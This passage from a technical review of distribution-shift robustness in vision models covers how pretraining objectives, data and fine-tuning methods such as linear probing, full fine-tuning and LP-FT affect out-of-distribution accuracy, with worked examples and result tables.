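*MultiMAE* (2022) lists results for other objectives, again with ViT-B networks fine-tuned on ImageNet. DINO, MAE and MoCo v3, a contrastive method, scored between 48.1% and 49.3% on ImageNet-R and between 35.4% and 35.6% on ImageNet-Sketch. Differences this small could come from fine-tuning details, since MAE scored one point lower on both tests in He and colleagues' paper. Only the corruption errors differed clearly, at 45.5 for DINO, 46.2 for MoCo v3 and 51.6 for MAE.

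The supervised network in the same list did much worse, scoring 43.5% on ImageNet-R and 31.4% on ImageNet-Sketch. But He and colleagues' supervised ViT-B scored 49.4% and 35.6%, as high as any of the self-supervised networks. A better training recipe with the same objective therefore raised accuracy by about six points on ImageNet-R and four on ImageNet-Sketch.

The choice of supervised baseline also affects the comparison in *SupMAE* (2022), which adds a supervised loss to MAE. SupMAE averaged 43.6% over the four shifted sets, with corruption error converted to a score, compared with 41.8% for MAE and 39.4% for DeiT, a supervised network. He and colleagues' supervised ViT-B scores 41.6% on the same average. With that baseline, SupMAE's advantage over supervised training falls from 4.2 points to 2.0, and MAE's falls from 2.4 to 0.2.

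### Linear probing and fine-tuning can rank objectives differently

With ViT-L on ImageNet, whether MoCo v3 or MAE was more accurate depended on the evaluation method. MoCo v3 did better in linear probing (77.6% vs. 75.8%), but MAE did better after full fine-tuning (85.9% vs. 84.1%).

A small example shows how fine-tuning can reverse a ranking based on linear probing. Suppose backbone A outputs two features, u and v, each equal to +1 or −1, and the class depends on whether they are equal. All four combinations are equally common. A linear head can classify at most three of them correctly, so linear probing gives 75%. Backbone B outputs a single feature that indicates the class directly but is wrong 10% of the time, so linear probing gives 90%. Suppose fine-tuning then adds a step that multiplies features. The product uv identifies the class perfectly, so A rises to 100%, while B stays at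 90% if the information needed to correct its errors is missing.

Kaiming He and colleagues found evidence that MAE's features are more like A's. Updating just the last of the 24 transformer blocks raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%, and MAE beat MoCo v3 whenever at least one block was updated. The last layers of a masked autoencoder also partly specialize in reconstructing pixels, which a deeper decoder can do instead. Increasing the decoder from one block to eight raised linear probing accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5% but barely changed accuracy after fine-tuning (84.8% to 84.9%).

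*Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared ViT-B/16 encoders at grading gemstone clarity. Supervised and contrastive features separated the grades better with a linear classifier, while a nonlinear classifier could use more of the information in MAE's features. The dataset was very small, and the study did not test a distribution shift.

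Linear probing and full fine-tuning both have drawbacks as tests of OOD accuracy. Linear probing underrates features that need further processing. Full fine-tuning changes the features, so the score also reflects any damage it does to them. Shi and colleagues used only linear heads, while He and colleagues tested the shifted ImageNet sets only after full fine-tuning. This difference could explain some of the disagreement between their results.

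### Encoders trained on web images without captions

CLIP usually had far more training data than encoders trained on images alone, so its success alone doesn't show that captions matter. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) trained CLIP and DINO with the same ViT-B/16 architecture on the same 10 million images. In linear probing on ImageNet, CLIP scored 65.8% and DINO 66.4%. They also performed similarly on the robustness benchmarks. This extends the earlier result for captions and labels to DINO's objective, which uses neither.

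Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) made the comparison at a much larger scale in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained encoders with one to seven billion weights on two billion web images, with captions for CLIP and without them for Web-DINO and Web-MAE. They froze each encoder, connected it to a language model, and fine-tuned the language model to answer questions about pictures. CLIP improved little beyond three billion weights, while Web-DINO kept improving and had the higher average score from five billion weights on.

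This evaluation tests the features broadly but does not test distribution shift. It does show that data can make up for a difference in objective. With two billion weights each, CLIP scored 36.1% on questions about charts and text in images, and Web-DINO scored 26.8%. When Fan and colleagues trained Web-DINO only on the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents, its score rose to 40.4%, so choosing different images changed accuracy more than adding captions did.

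Recent encoders released for general use are harder to interpret because they combine objectives. DINOv3, from Meta, minimizes

L = L_DINO + L_iBOT + 0.1 L_Koleo.

The first term of the pretraining objective matches views of an image, the second predicts features of hidden patches, and the third spreads the features of different images apart. A later stage adds a term that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model, mainly to help with tasks such as outlining objects.

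Google's SigLIP 2 relies on captions but also uses several losses. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, start with a yes-or-no question for every image and caption in a batch:

ln(1 + exp(−y(t·sim + b))),

where y is 1 if the image and caption belong together and −1 if they don't, and t and b are learned numbers. They add a loss for generating captions, and in the last fifth of training they add view matching and masked prediction. With ViT-L at the same image size, zero-shot accuracy rose from 80.5% for the first SigLIP to 82.5% on ImageNet, and from 77.9% to 83.0% on ObjectNet. They also changed the training data, so we can't attribute the gain to any one of the new losses.

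Siméoni and colleagues compared such encoders by training linear heads on ImageNet with the backbones frozen. Perception Encoder is another caption-trained model from Meta.

| Encoder | Main training signal | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-DINO, 7 billion weights | Images alone | 85.9% | 75.6% | 64.0% | 71.6% | 69.7% |
| DINOv2, 1.1 billion | Images alone | 87.3% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 81.7% | 66.4% |
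| DINOv3, 6.7 billion | Images alone | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 86.9% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2, 1 billion | Captions | 89.1% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 89.0% | 80.2% |

Captions are not necessary for high OOD accuracy. DINOv3 came within about two points of the best caption-trained encoder on every test. Web-DINO is about as large as DINOv3 and has a similar objective, yet it scored 15.5 points lower on ImageNet-R and 9.3 points lower on ObjectNet. Encoders with similar objectives can therefore differ far more than DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 do.

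Data probably explain part of that difference, though the length and details of training also changed. Siméoni and colleagues selected about 1.7 billion images from a pool of 17 billion Instagram images to cover visual concepts evenly. They added images similar to those in existing datasets and devoted 10% of training to ImageNet images without their labels. In shorter runs with the same objective, switching from the raw pool to this mixture raised accuracy from 84.8% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 70.3% to 72.8% on ObjectNet. The near-equal gains suggest that the mixture improved the encoder overall rather than specifically helping it with unusual scenes.

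### Which shifts still separate the objectives?

When the data is matched, the choice of objective makes little difference to the accuracy of ViT-B networks under style shifts. After full fine-tuning, all the well-trained networks scored within about 1.5 points of one another on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The gap between masked and supervised training was much larger for bigger networks, but so was the gap in ID accuracy. No comparison has yet matched the data, network size and amount of training for all three objectives and then tested them under shift with both linear probing and fine-tuning.

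Transfer between countries' health records gives a similar result. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) pretrained the same encoder on about 400,000 patients from a Taiwanese database, either to predict a medical outcome or to fill in masked entries, before adapting it to its new setting. On four reported scores, the two objectives differed by at most 0.009, with uncertainties of 0.002 to 0.007. Masked pretraining had the practical advantage of needing only one encoder for all outcomes, while supervised pretraining needed one for each.

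*Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) tested how well encoders trained on one collection of disaster photographs classified images from another. The self-supervised methods SimCLR, BYOL, MoCo and DINO transferred best, and SimCLR was strongest when labels were scarce. On the satellite-image dataset FMoW, however, supervised training did better, so the better objective for a new collection of images may depend on the task and the number of labels.

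The objective matters most clearly when images contain misleading cues, and this is true of real photographs as well as artificial images. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) adds guidance from a language model to supervised training. One version raised accuracy by only 1.3 points on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet, and 1.5 points on ImageNet-R, but from 61.3% to 75.9% on CelebA, a set of face photographs used in the paper to test reliance on shortcuts.

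## Which failures does pretraining leave in place?

Pretraining can raise effective robustness substantially on ImageNet-Sketch but hardly at all on ImageNet-V2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the difference with the rule of thumb that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to kinds of input missing from its fine-tuning data but does not correct biases in that data.

### New inputs and new proportions

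Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to tell cats from dogs, and 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors while 90% of the dogs are outdoors. The model will probably rely partly on the setting. If its users mostly photograph cats outdoors and dogs indoors, it will make many mistakes, even though the training photographs included both animals in both settings. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this an in-support shift, because any of the new photographs could reasonably have come from the fine-tuning distribution.

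An out-of-support shift brings inputs that could not reasonably have come from the training distribution. For example, the training photographs may all show daylight scenes, while users take theirs at night. Daylight photographs give the model no information about how to treat darkness, so it relies on the features it had before fine-tuning. A pretrained network may already have features that change little with lighting, which a network trained from scratch has had no chance to learn.

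### A theorem for logistic regression

Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a version of the rule for logistic regression. This is a linear classifier that gives an input x the score w·x and predicts the class, y = +1 or −1, from the sign of the score. Training minimizes

Σ ln(1 + exp(−y w·x))

by gradient descent from initial weights w₀, which may be random or come from pretraining.

The theorem has two assumptions. The training inputs must lie in a subspace W with fewer dimensions than the input has, so that there is at least one direction in which they never vary. The loss must also have a minimum. This rules out data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, because ever larger weights would then keep lowering the loss. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent converges to

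ŵ = w* + w₀⊥,

where w* lies in W and depends only on the training data, and w₀⊥ is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to W.

The proof uses the fact that each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs. Those inputs all lie in W, so the part of the weights perpendicular to W never changes. Within W, the loss has only one minimum, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point.

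A two-dimensional version of the cats and dogs example illustrates this. Let x₁ be +1 if the animal has a dog's shape and −1 if it has a cat's, and suppose that shape gives the right answer for 80% of the training photographs. Let x₂ be 0 for photographs taken by day and 1 for those taken at night. All the training photographs were taken by day, so W is the x₁ axis. The loss is lowest at w₁ = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The last two columns show the scores for an animal with a cat's shape. These scores should be negative.

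| Start | Initial weights | Final weights | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | (3, 0) | (1.39, 0) | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Random | (−0.5, 2) | (1.39, 2) | −1.39 | 0.61 |

The two models agree on every daytime photograph, but only the pretrained one recognizes the cat at night. Fine-tuning erased the pretrained model's initial weight of 3 on shape but left its initial weight of 0 on darkness unchanged.

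Now let x₂ be the setting instead, +1 outdoors and −1 indoors, with 90% of dogs outdoors and 90% of cats indoors. If shape and setting are independent within each class, the loss is lowest at w = (ln 4, ln 9) = (1.39, 2.20). The setting has the larger weight, so the model's prediction always matches it. The model classifies 90% of photographs like the training ones correctly, but only 10% if the association reverses. All four combinations of shape and setting occur in training, so W is the whole plane, no perpendicular part remains, and pretraining cannot change any prediction.

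The proof does not extend to deep networks. Their loss can have many minima, so the starting point may affect predictions even on familiar kinds of input. Full fine-tuning also changes the features, which leaves no fixed subspace to project onto, and large networks often fit their training data perfectly, which violates the second assumption. In practice, people also stop training before it converges. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that CLIP kept substantial effective robustness even on an in-support shift when they fine-tuned it with a low learning rate or for few passes through the data. Its accuracy was then generally lower on both familiar and shifted images.

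The theorem also does not imply that the surviving part of the initial weights is useful. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite work by Hadi Salman and colleagues, who pretrained a network on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. The fine-tuned network remained highly sensitive to tennis balls, a class in ImageNet but not CIFAR-10, while a network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them.

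### Tests on altered and natural images

To test the rule on deep networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet to create two shifts of each type.

| Shift | Fine-tuning images | Test images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Class frequency | Half the classes are four times as common as the rest | The frequencies are reversed | In-support |
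| New tint | No tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

After fine-tuning, CLIP and another pretrained vision transformer had substantial effective robustness on both out-of-support shifts and almost none on the in-support ones. The baseline for this measure was fitted to a network of the same design trained from scratch. Training the head first, or starting from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, did not help with the in-support shifts.

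Changing the strength of the bias mostly made no difference. But when 90% of the training images had their class's tint, the pretrained models did better than the baseline predicted. Images with a random tint were then so rare that they were almost new to the model, so the two types of shift differ in degree.

Natural shifts usually combine in-support and out-of-support examples, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues split each shifted dataset into these two groups. They trained a classifier to tell ImageNet's images from the shifted ones, and used its probabilities to estimate how likely each shifted image was under ImageNet's distribution relative to the shifted distribution. Images with a ratio below 0.2 went into the out-of-support group. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness in this group than in the in-support group. The difference remained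 after the researchers reweighted the images to make both groups equally difficult.

The in-support groups were small, though, with 162 of 50,889 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions. An accuracy near 50% on 162 images is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

ImageNet-V2 fits the rule less well. The classifier put 8,080 of the 10,000 ImageNet-V2 images in the out-of-support group, yet pretrained models gained very little in either group. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these images are too similar to ImageNet's for extrapolation to be the problem, and that accuracy falls because more of them are hard to classify. This agrees with Recht and colleagues' explanation of the original drop. The result also means that pretraining may not help even when a classifier can tell two sets of images apart.

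### Correcting the fine-tuning data

If pretraining and bias correction address different failures, combining them should help more than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMoW satellite images, where a model has to handle later years and do well in poorly represented regions. They used a CLIP ResNet-50 to help with extrapolation and deep feature reweighting to reduce bias. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the model's final layer, on data weighted so that every region counts equally.

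Pretraining and retraining the final layer each raised effective robustness, and combining them raised it most. They mostly corrected different mistakes, as the rule predicts. However, the final layer was retrained on out-of-distribution images, so some of its gain may come from the additional images rather than the equal weighting. Miller and colleagues, by contrast, found that ImageNet pretraining left models on the usual FMoW line, which may be because the pretrained models were different.

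Someone who can correct the data may need very few examples. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can use gender as a cue to hair color. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst-performing of four groups: blond women, non-blond women, blond men and non-blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA gave little effective robustness over training from scratch.

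They then took 32 photographs of women and used an image-editing model to make a copy of each with the opposite hair color. They kept only the edits to the hair, so the two classes differed only in hair color. Fine-tuning on these 64 images gave a more robust classifier than fine-tuning on the whole dataset, and the classifier's overall accuracy was also high. Networks trained from scratch on edited pairs were robust too, but they needed many more images to reach comparable accuracy.

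The 64 images included no men. Pretrained models extrapolated from women to men better than networks trained from scratch, which is consistent with the rule about which failures pretraining can fix. Balancing blond and non-blond women without editing the images also worked, but less well.

The result is less surprising because CLIP started as a zero-shot classifier and received only 16 weight updates, one for each pass through a single batch of 64 images. Some of the robustness may therefore come from the zero-shot model, which CelebA's bias had not affected. Someone with only 64 images would also find the result harder to repeat, because they could not choose the training settings as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did, by averaging over 32 sets of images drawn from a pool of 16,000.

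### Misleading cues learned in pretraining

Pretraining data have biases of their own, and a zero-shot model has no fine-tuning that might correct them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for such biases with a new test set, CounterAnimal. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist and labeled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they kept the backgrounds on which one CLIP model did best and worst, if the two accuracies differed by more than five points.

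The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees. Its accuracy fell by an average of 30.2 points. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the test's backgrounds were chosen based on this model's own accuracy. Other CLIP models, which give a fairer picture, all did worse on the difficult backgrounds too. In the table, the OpenAI dataset contains 400 million image-text pairs and the others contain about two billion each. DFN was filtered for quality.

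| Image encoder | Pretraining data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

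Wang and colleagues conclude that larger encoders and better data reduce reliance on misleading cues, while more data alone does not. For encoders trained on LAION-2B, the drop in accuracy from easy to hard backgrounds shrinks from 20.0 to 10.6 points as the encoders get larger. But the larger encoders are also more accurate on the easy backgrounds. On the logit scale, which adjusts for this, the drop is between 0.7 and 0.9 for every model in the table, so most of the improvement seems to come from higher accuracy in general.

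They also found that ordinary ImageNet classifiers were more robust than CLIP on this test. The test favors the ImageNet classifiers because its hard backgrounds are the ones on which a CLIP model was least accurate. *From What to How* (2025) used misleading images selected in other ways and found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers, though CLIP did worse when a class name had two meanings or the picture contained written words.

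It is also unclear how much of the drop on CounterAnimal is due to the background. A vulture is more likely to have its wings spread in the sky than in a tree, for instance. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar animals. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut the animals out and placed them on plain gray. The gap hardly changed for some models, staying at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 pretrained on DataComp, another filtered dataset.

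Tests that put the same animals on different backgrounds give clearer evidence that CLIP uses the background as a cue. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. When Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds from similar images, a larger CLIP model's accuracy on its worst group rose from 83.6% to 96.7%, so it can recognize most of these birds by their appearance.

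Adapting CLIP to a task can also introduce biases from the new data. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs that lack the usual cues for their class. CLIP's effective robustness fell significantly after the researchers trained a linear head on ImageNet. They kept the image encoder frozen, so the new head must have caused the drop. This agrees with the rule that the adaptation data determine which available cues a model relies on.

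### Hospitals and camera traps

Tissue slides are a harder test for pretraining because the web has few of them. Researchers have therefore built pathology foundation models, large networks pretrained on collections of slides. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) found in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* that twelve of these models consistently outperformed ResNets, both on new groups of images and under eleven realistic distortions. Medium-sized models did as well as or better than larger ones.

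But these models also learn to recognize which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) found that the features of all ten models it tested strongly encoded the hospital. A classifier could identify the hospital from the features more accurately than the type of cancer.

Such traces do harm only if the head uses them, and De Jong and colleagues found that it often does. When a classifier mistook one cancer type for another, the error tended to come from similar-looking images of the wrong type from the same hospital. If one hospital supplied most of the examples of a cancer, a model could treat that hospital's stain as a sign of the disease. This is the same failure as with the indoor cats, and it would show up if the mix of cancers at each hospital changed, even without any new kind of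 slide.

Their robustness index compares how often an image's nearest neighbors in feature space share its biological class with how often they share its hospital. A value above 1 means they share the class more often. Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, exceeded 1, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). The paper also summarizes a later study of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues. In that study, models pretrained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.692), but none was fully robust. Standardizing the stain colors and adjusting the features for differences between hospitals did not eliminate the loss of accuracy.

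The problem is much worse in some models than in others. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) measured how strongly slides cluster by hospital and found a score of 0.686 for PLIP but only 0.028 for KEEP. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models by robustness and found nearly the same order on three benchmarks. The choice of pretrained model therefore matters, even though more pretraining has not removed the hospital's influence.

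Camera traps combine both failures. A fixed camera photographs many animals against the same background, so the background may predict the species at that site but not elsewhere. New sites also have vegetation and lighting that are missing from the fine-tuning data. Pretraining raised effective robustness on iWildCam, but *WildIng* (2026) reports that wildlife models built on CLIP and similar networks still often perform poorly in new regions after doing well in familiar ones. It found that adding text to each image's representation reduced the problem.

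Photographs from one camera are not independent, so *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) tests its wildlife classifiers on three collections that supplied no training images. It estimates uncertainty by resampling whole camera sites where the data include site labels, because resampling single photographs would make the scores look more certain than they are.

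## Why does fine-tuning lose out-of-domain accuracy, and does training the head first prevent it?

Pretrained models tend to lose effective robustness as fine-tuning proceeds. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) measured it after every pass through the fine-tuning data. The networks were either pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, or pretrained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million images, and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Effective robustness rose at first, peaked and then declined. By the end of fine-tuning, it was gone on ImageNet-V2 and nearly gone on CIFAR-10.1, a close reproduction of the CIFAR-10 test set, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any stage.

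OOD accuracy kept rising along with ID accuracy during this fading. On ImageNet-V2, the pretrained networks ended on the line but were more accurate than when they had been above it.

Forgetting what was learned in pretraining doesn't seem to explain the loss of out-of-domain accuracy. A ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. When Andreassen and colleagues mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, the network kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet but retained no more effective robustness than it did without them.

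Changes to the backbone can't be the whole explanation either. Training only the head of the JFT networks (linear probing) kept the features fixed, yet effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 still vanished. On CIFAR-10, head-only training and full fine-tuning gave about the same effective robustness for six architectures. A new head can therefore remove the robustness advantage by itself, presumably by relying on whatever cues work in the fine-tuning data. CLIP also lost effective robustness when a linear head was trained on ImageNet with the encoder frozen.

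On some shifts, full fine-tuning also gives lower OOD accuracy than linear probing, even though its ID accuracy is higher. A user would notice this loss, and it has a different explanation.

### Features change only where the training data vary

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyzed the smallest network that has both a backbone and a head. An input x is a list of d numbers. The backbone is a matrix B that turns it into k features, and the head is a vector v that combines the features into a prediction, vᵀBx. The true rule has the same form, v⋆ᵀB⋆x. If the rows of X are the training inputs and Y holds the correct outputs, training minimizes the squared error

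‖XBᵀv − Y‖².

Full fine-tuning updates B by following the gradient

2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

downhill. (The main text of the paper prints this formula with the sign reversed and a transpose missing, but the appendix has it right.) The important part is the X at the right-hand end. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then Xu = 0, so the gradient times u is also zero. No step of training changes Bu, the features of an input in that direction. The features of inputs like the training data do change.

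The theorem about logistic regression uses the same fact, but there it was harmless because the weights in untrained directions kept their pretrained values. Here a single head uses both the features that training has changed and those it has not. As the head adjusts to the changed features, its predictions from the unchanged ones become less accurate. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

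In a small example of the effect, the input has two numbers, and the pretrained backbone computes one feature from them with weights b = (1, 1). The true rule has weights w = (2, 2), so a head of 2 gives the correct output for every input. All the training data lie along x = (1, 0), where the correct output is 2.

Linear probing solves v × 1 = 2 for the head v, which gives v = 2. The model then has weights (2, 2) and is correct on every input, including inputs such as (0, 1) that it never trained on.

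Full fine-tuning from a head of v = 0 changes v and the first feature weight, b₁, together. If the steps are very small and r = vb₁ − 2 is the current error, v changes at the rate −2rb₁ and b₁ at the rate −2rv. Both v² and b₁² therefore change at the rate −4rvb₁, so v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1. Training ends when vb₁ = 2, and the only positive solution to these two equations is v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The second feature weight is still 1.

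| Starting head | Final head | Final feature weights | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | (1.60, 1) | 2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.41 | (1.41, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

All the models fit the training data perfectly, but the first two fall well short of the correct answer, 2, on the new input. Stopping early wouldn't help. In the first row, the head rises from 0 to 1.25 during training, so the prediction for (0, 1) never exceeds 1.25. To predict 2 for that input, the head would have to reach 2. b₁ would then be √5, or about 2.24, and the prediction for the training input would be 4.47.

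In the last row, fine-tuning starts from the head that linear probing finds. The error is already zero, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. This is the idea behind LP-FT, which trains the head first and then fine-tunes all the weights. Others had used the procedure before, but Kumar and colleagues were the first to propose it for OOD accuracy.

### What the theory guarantees

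The general version of the first row is Theorem 3.3. It gives a minimum OOD error for full fine-tuning that holds at every moment of training:

√(OOD error) ≥ √σ_min(Σ) × [(cos θ_max / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε].

The error is the average squared error on the shifted data, and w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆ is the true rule written as a single set of weights. The other quantities are as follows.

| Quantity | Meaning | Effect of a larger value on the minimum error |
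|---|---|---|
| φ | Mismatch between the starting head v₀ and the best head, with φ² = \|(v₀·v⋆)² − (v⋆·v⋆)²\| | Raises it |
| cos θ_max | How far the pretrained features extend beyond the directions that the training inputs span; it is 0 if some combination of features depends only on those directions | Raises it |
| σ_min(Σ) | Mean squared size of the shifted inputs along the direction where it is smallest | Raises it |
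| k | Number of features | Lowers it |
| ε | Upper limit on the distance between the pretrained features and the ideal ones | Lowers it |

If the pretrained features are good and the shifted data include directions that the training data lack, full fine-tuning from a random head cannot reach low OOD error at any point in training. The proof uses the same reasoning as the example. Training doesn't change the features in the missing directions, so the head can predict correctly from them only if it comes close to v⋆. But the head and the backbone change together, and by the time the head had moved that far, the features of familiar inputs would have changed enough to cause errors on those inputs.

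The theorem's minimum error is lower when the pretrained features are worse, because errors from pretraining and fine-tuning could cancel out. Kumar and colleagues think such cancellation is unlikely but could not rule it out. The theorem also guarantees errors only in some untrained directions, though they conjecture that fine-tuning causes errors in all of them.

As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, linear probing's OOD error becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. When the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning has lower ID error under mild conditions, because it can correct the features and linear probing cannot.

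Proposition 3.7 shows that if the pretrained features are perfect, LP-FT has no OOD error, while full fine-tuning from a random head has some throughout training. This guarantee is weak because it only covers a case where LP-FT is unnecessary. With perfect features, linear probing already finds the right answer, and the second stage of LP-FT does nothing, as in the last row of the example. Kumar and colleagues call the result a "first cut", and they did not find an upper bound on LP-FT's error when the features are imperfect.

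Another invented example shows what can happen in that case. Let the input have three numbers, with true weights (2, 2, 2) and pretrained feature weights (1, 0.5, 1), so the second weight is too small. The training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). No head fits both, and linear probing gives v = 2.4, which is too large for the first input and too small for the second. Fine-tuning from there (LP-FT) fits both inputs by changing the first two feature weights and moving the head to 2.42. On the untrained input (0, 0, 1), where 2 is correct, LP-FT predicts 2.42 and full fine-tuning from a head of 0 predicts 1.51. LP-FT's error of 0.42 is slightly smaller than full fine-tuning's 0.49, but slightly larger than the 0.40 from linear probing alone.

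### Ten distribution shifts

Real networks have many layers and imperfect features, so Kumar and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning on six datasets and measuring OOD accuracy on ten shifted tests. They used a CLIP ViT-B/16 for four of these tests, the shifted ImageNet sets other than ObjectNet. For the other six, they used ResNet-50 networks pretrained with CLIP or a version of MoCo.

In Living-17 and Entity-30, the classes stay the same but their members change. For example, the training images of bears show black bears and sloth bears, and the test images show brown bears and polar bears. FMoW's training set is satellite images of North America, and its test images are from Africa and Europe. DomainNet's training set is sketches, and its test images are photographs, paintings and clipart. STL is a separate collection that shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Learning rates and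 stopping points were chosen by ID accuracy only.

| OOD test | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30 | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17 | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| FMoW | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Average of all ten tests | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

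Average in-distribution (ID) accuracy was 85.1% for full fine-tuning, 82.9% for linear probing and 85.7% for LP-FT. Full fine-tuning was 2.2 points more accurate than linear probing on ID images but 6.9 points less accurate on shifted ones. LP-FT had the best average on both.

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten tests. The two exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 (71.5% for full fine-tuning, 69.7% for linear probing), which were designed to reproduce the original test sets. Their images differ little from the fine-tuning data, so they vary in few directions that the data doesn't cover, where fine-tuning could distort the features. The features that fine-tuning improves for familiar images also help on these new ones.

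Three tests account for much of the average gap. Linear probing beat full fine-tuning by 24.2 points on DomainNet, 18.2 on ImageNet-R and 17.9 on ImageNet-A, but by no more than 6 on any other test. DomainNet is unusual because full fine-tuning was also 4.9 points worse than linear probing on in-domain sketches. Kumar and colleagues suggest that its training set of about 20,000 images may have been too small.

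LP-FT also raised effective robustness. At a point where both CIFAR-10 models had 97.2% ID accuracy, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and full fine-tuning scored 81.8%.

But LP-FT did not always beat linear probing. On Entity-30 it was 0.9 points behind, which is within the uncertainty. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with CLIP models, linear probing had higher OOD accuracy than LP-FT with both a ResNet-50 (78.6% against 77.0%) and a ViT-B/16 (87.6% against 86.1%). LP-FT still beat full fine-tuning, which scored 67.3% and 81.5%, and had the highest ID accuracy of the three methods.

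### Checking the explanation

Higher accuracy for LP-FT doesn't prove that feature distortion was the problem, so Kumar and colleagues checked several other predictions of the theory. If full fine-tuning just overfitted the training images, stopping training at the right time should fix the problem. They chose each method's settings by OOD accuracy, which nobody could do in practice. Full fine-tuning improved to an average of 61.3%, but linear probing was still more accurate, at 67.1%. Full fine-tuning overtook it only on FMoW.

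Feature quality mattered, as expected. With an older MoCo network that was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on Living-17 both in-domain (96% against 92%) and out-of-domain (71% against 66%). There is therefore little reason to preserve pretrained features when they are poor.

They also measured how far each image's features moved during training, using the Euclidean distance between the features before and after. The table shows the average distances, multiplied by 100.

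| Living-17 images | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.88 | 0.11 |
| Shifted | 1.67 | 0.09 |

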